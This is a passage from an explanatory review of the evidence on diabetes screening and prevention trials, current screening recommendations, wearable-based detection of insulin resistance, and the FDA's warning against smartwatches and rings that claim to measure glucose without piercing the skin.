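*Effect of early intensive multifactorial therapy on 5-year cardiovascular outcomes* (Griffin, Borch-Johnsen and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of ADDITION-Europe, a trial of whether people with diabetes found by screening do better with more intensive treatment. The trial assigned 343 practices in Denmark, the Netherlands and the UK to routine or intensive treatment of glucose, blood pressure and cholesterol. Among 3,057 patients, 7.2% of the intensive group and 8.5% of the routine group had a first cardiovascular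 event within about five years. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' event rates, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.05, so the data are consistent with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

Griffin, Rutten and colleagues (2018) found in *Long-term effects of intensive multifactorial therapy* that, after ten years, the ratio was 0.87 (0.73 to 1.04) for cardiovascular events and 0.90 (0.76 to 1.07) for deaths. By then the two groups were receiving similar treatment. Weight, HbA1c, blood pressure and cholesterol had improved in both groups.

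Every patient in ADDITION-Europe was diagnosed early, so the trial compared intensive treatment with routine care and did not test early against late detection. Routine care in the trial's countries was already good, which left less room for the intensive programme to improve on it. Where newly diagnosed patients get little care, the difference between the two treatments might be larger, but early detection might also achieve less.

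Benefits can take a long time to appear. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study randomly assigned people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes to intensive or conventional glucose control. According to the USPSTF, intensive control with insulin or a sulfonylurea, a drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin, reduced deaths by 13% over 20 years but not over shorter periods. *Forty-four Years of the UK Prospective Diabetes Study* reports that deaths were still 10% lower at the latest follow-up, with 26% fewer complications in small blood vessels. These results make it more plausible that ten years was too short for the screening trials to show a benefit, but they do not prove that screening works, because the study recruited people whose diabetes had already been diagnosed.

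### Preventing diabetes in people with prediabetes

The evidence is clearer for delaying diabetes. The American Diabetes Prevention Program randomly assigned adults with prediabetes to an intensive diet and exercise programme, metformin or a placebo. *The Diabetes Prevention Program and Its Outcomes Study* (Crandall, Dabelea and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 2.8 years the diet and exercise programme had reduced new cases by 58%, and metformin had reduced them by 31%.

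The researchers then offered lifestyle sessions to everyone, including the placebo group, and continued to follow them. Over about 21 years, the reductions shrank to 24% for the lifestyle group and 17% for the metformin group. Knowler, Doherty and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-term effects and effect heterogeneity of lifestyle and metformin interventions* that median time free of diabetes was 3.5 years longer with the lifestyle program and 2.5 years longer with metformin than with placebo. Most of this gain came from the first three years.

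Yet Crandall and colleagues found no significant effect of either treatment on cardiovascular disease or on damage to small blood vessels. Participants who never developed diabetes had less of that damage than those who did, but this comparison was not randomised, and people who stay free of diabetes probably started out healthier.

Only one prevention trial has reported fewer deaths. Researchers in Da Qing, China, assigned 577 people whose blood glucose after a test drink was high but below the diabetic range to diet, exercise, both or neither. After six years, 68% of the control group had developed diabetes, compared with 41% to 46% of the other groups, according to *The Evolution of Diabetes Treatment Through the Ages*. After 30 years, 45.7% of the people in the combined intervention groups had died, compared with 56.3% of the controls. The USPSTF warns that the groups differed at the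 start in ways that probably favoured the intervention. *Non-diabetes status after diagnosis of impaired glucose tolerance* notes that a Finnish trial found no reduction in cardiovascular disease over ten years. None of the three trials was large enough to measure cardiovascular effects reliably, according to *Type 2 Diabetes Prevention Programs*.

All three trials chose participants by blood test, so their results apply to people flagged by a watch only if a blood test also shows prediabetes. Knowler and colleagues found that the lifestyle programme prevented more cases among people who started with higher glucose and HbA1c, so people with normal values would probably gain less.

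### Current screening recommendations

In 2021, the USPSTF recommended screening for diabetes in adults aged 35 to 70 who are overweight or obese and have no symptoms. It advises doctors to consider starting earlier for people from groups with high rates of diabetes and for people with a family history, previous gestational diabetes or polycystic ovary syndrome. For Asian Americans, it suggests a BMI cut-off of 23 instead of 25. Repeating the blood test every three years may be reasonable after a normal result, though evidence on the interval is limited.

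At that time, the American Diabetes Association recommended testing all adults from age 45, and earlier for those with excess weight and another risk factor. It has since lowered the general starting age to 35.

The panel recommended screening even though neither screening trial reduced deaths. It combined indirect evidence that blood tests can identify prediabetes, that lifestyle programmes delay diabetes, and that good glucose control reduces complications in the long run. From this it concluded with moderate certainty that screening has a moderate net benefit. A critic could reply that this is the same kind of chain as the one in the table above, and that losses at each step could leave little benefit. *Screening strategies for adults with type 2 diabetes mellitus* mentions a Cochrane review that found only one trial comparing screening with no screening, and says that guidelines from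 several other bodies rest on expert opinion and local practice.

A sensor model takes more steps than a blood test to improve a patient's outcome, because its alerts must first lead to a blood test. It would therefore need its own evidence that it improves outcomes.

### Sensor-based detection in practice

A search in December 2026 found no trial or prospective deployment of sensor-based diabetes detection that measured confirmed diagnoses, treatment or health. *SweetDeep* and the smartphone study by Avram and colleagues included people who learned during the research that they had diabetes, but they learned this from blood tests that the researchers gave everyone. Neither study measured how many people would get a blood test because of an alert. Papers that claim clinical use of models built on untraceable Kaggle data do not provide this evidence either.

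Companies have begun to sell related features. On 24 September 2026, Google released insulin resistance trends for the Pixel Watch 3, 4 and 5 (Mehta, 2026, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*). The tool combines movement, air pressure, heart rate and skin temperature readings, and notifies users of signs that their insulin resistance has shifted (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Google Wearables to Track Insulin Resistance in Consumer Tech First*). It does not display glucose. Google says its new tools can serve as an early warning of diabetes (Cooper, 2026, *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure*).

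The search found no figures on how many notified users then had a blood test, or what the tests showed. These figures would be useful because *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers* concluded that, across a whole population, wearable data may add little to predictions based on demographics. Google's feature may use a different model and could do better.

A company with millions of users could test such a feature quickly by randomly delaying the alerts for half of its consenting users and counting confirmed new diagnoses in both halves. If usual care finds a fifth of undiagnosed cases in a year, the shares assumed earlier imply about 56 new diagnoses per 10,000 people without alerts and about 140 per 10,000 with them. That difference would be easy to detect. A trial measuring complications or deaths would need far more people and many more years, but it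 would be unnecessary if the first trial found no extra diagnoses.

### Watches that claim to measure glucose

Estimating glucose is more immediately dangerous than screening, because some people use the reading to decide how much insulin to inject. Suppose a woman's glucose is 130 mg/dL, but her watch displays 220 and she wants to bring it down to 120. If one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, she will inject two units. By this calculation, her real glucose would fall to 30, far below the level of 54 that doctors regard as seriously low. The Clarke error grid places the watch's reading in zone B, which many papers report as clinically acceptable.

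A device whose readings stay close to the average can cause the opposite mistake. Someone whose glucose has fallen to 50 mg/dL needs sugar at once, but may see no reason to take any if their watch displays 115.

In February 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the public not to buy or use watches or rings that are claimed to measure glucose without piercing the skin. *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (2024) states that the agency had not authorised, cleared or approved any such device to measure or estimate glucose on its own. The FDA warned that a wrong reading can lead to an overdose of insulin or other glucose-lowering drugs, and then to confusion, coma or death within hours. The warning covers every brand, but not watches that only display readings from an authorised CGM.

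A news search in late 2026 found no later FDA statement that changes this position. The new glucose sensors the agency authorised that year were CGMs. In June, FDA (2026) cleared Dexcom's Stelo for sale without a prescription to people aged two and over who do not use insulin. In August, FDA (2026) authorised Libre Duo, which monitors glucose and ketones, acids that can build up to dangerous levels when the body lacks insulin.

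A Samsung watch that measures glucose itself was still a rumour in June 2026 (Gonzales, 2026, *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking*). A ring that measures glucose in sweat was a prototype in July (TechSpot, *This smart ring can measure your blood sugar using sweat*). In November, Huawei instead revealed the Sence G1, a separate CGM whose readings appear on the company's watches (Mehta, 2026, *After BP monitoring smartwatches, HUAWEI reveals its first continuous glucose monitor*).
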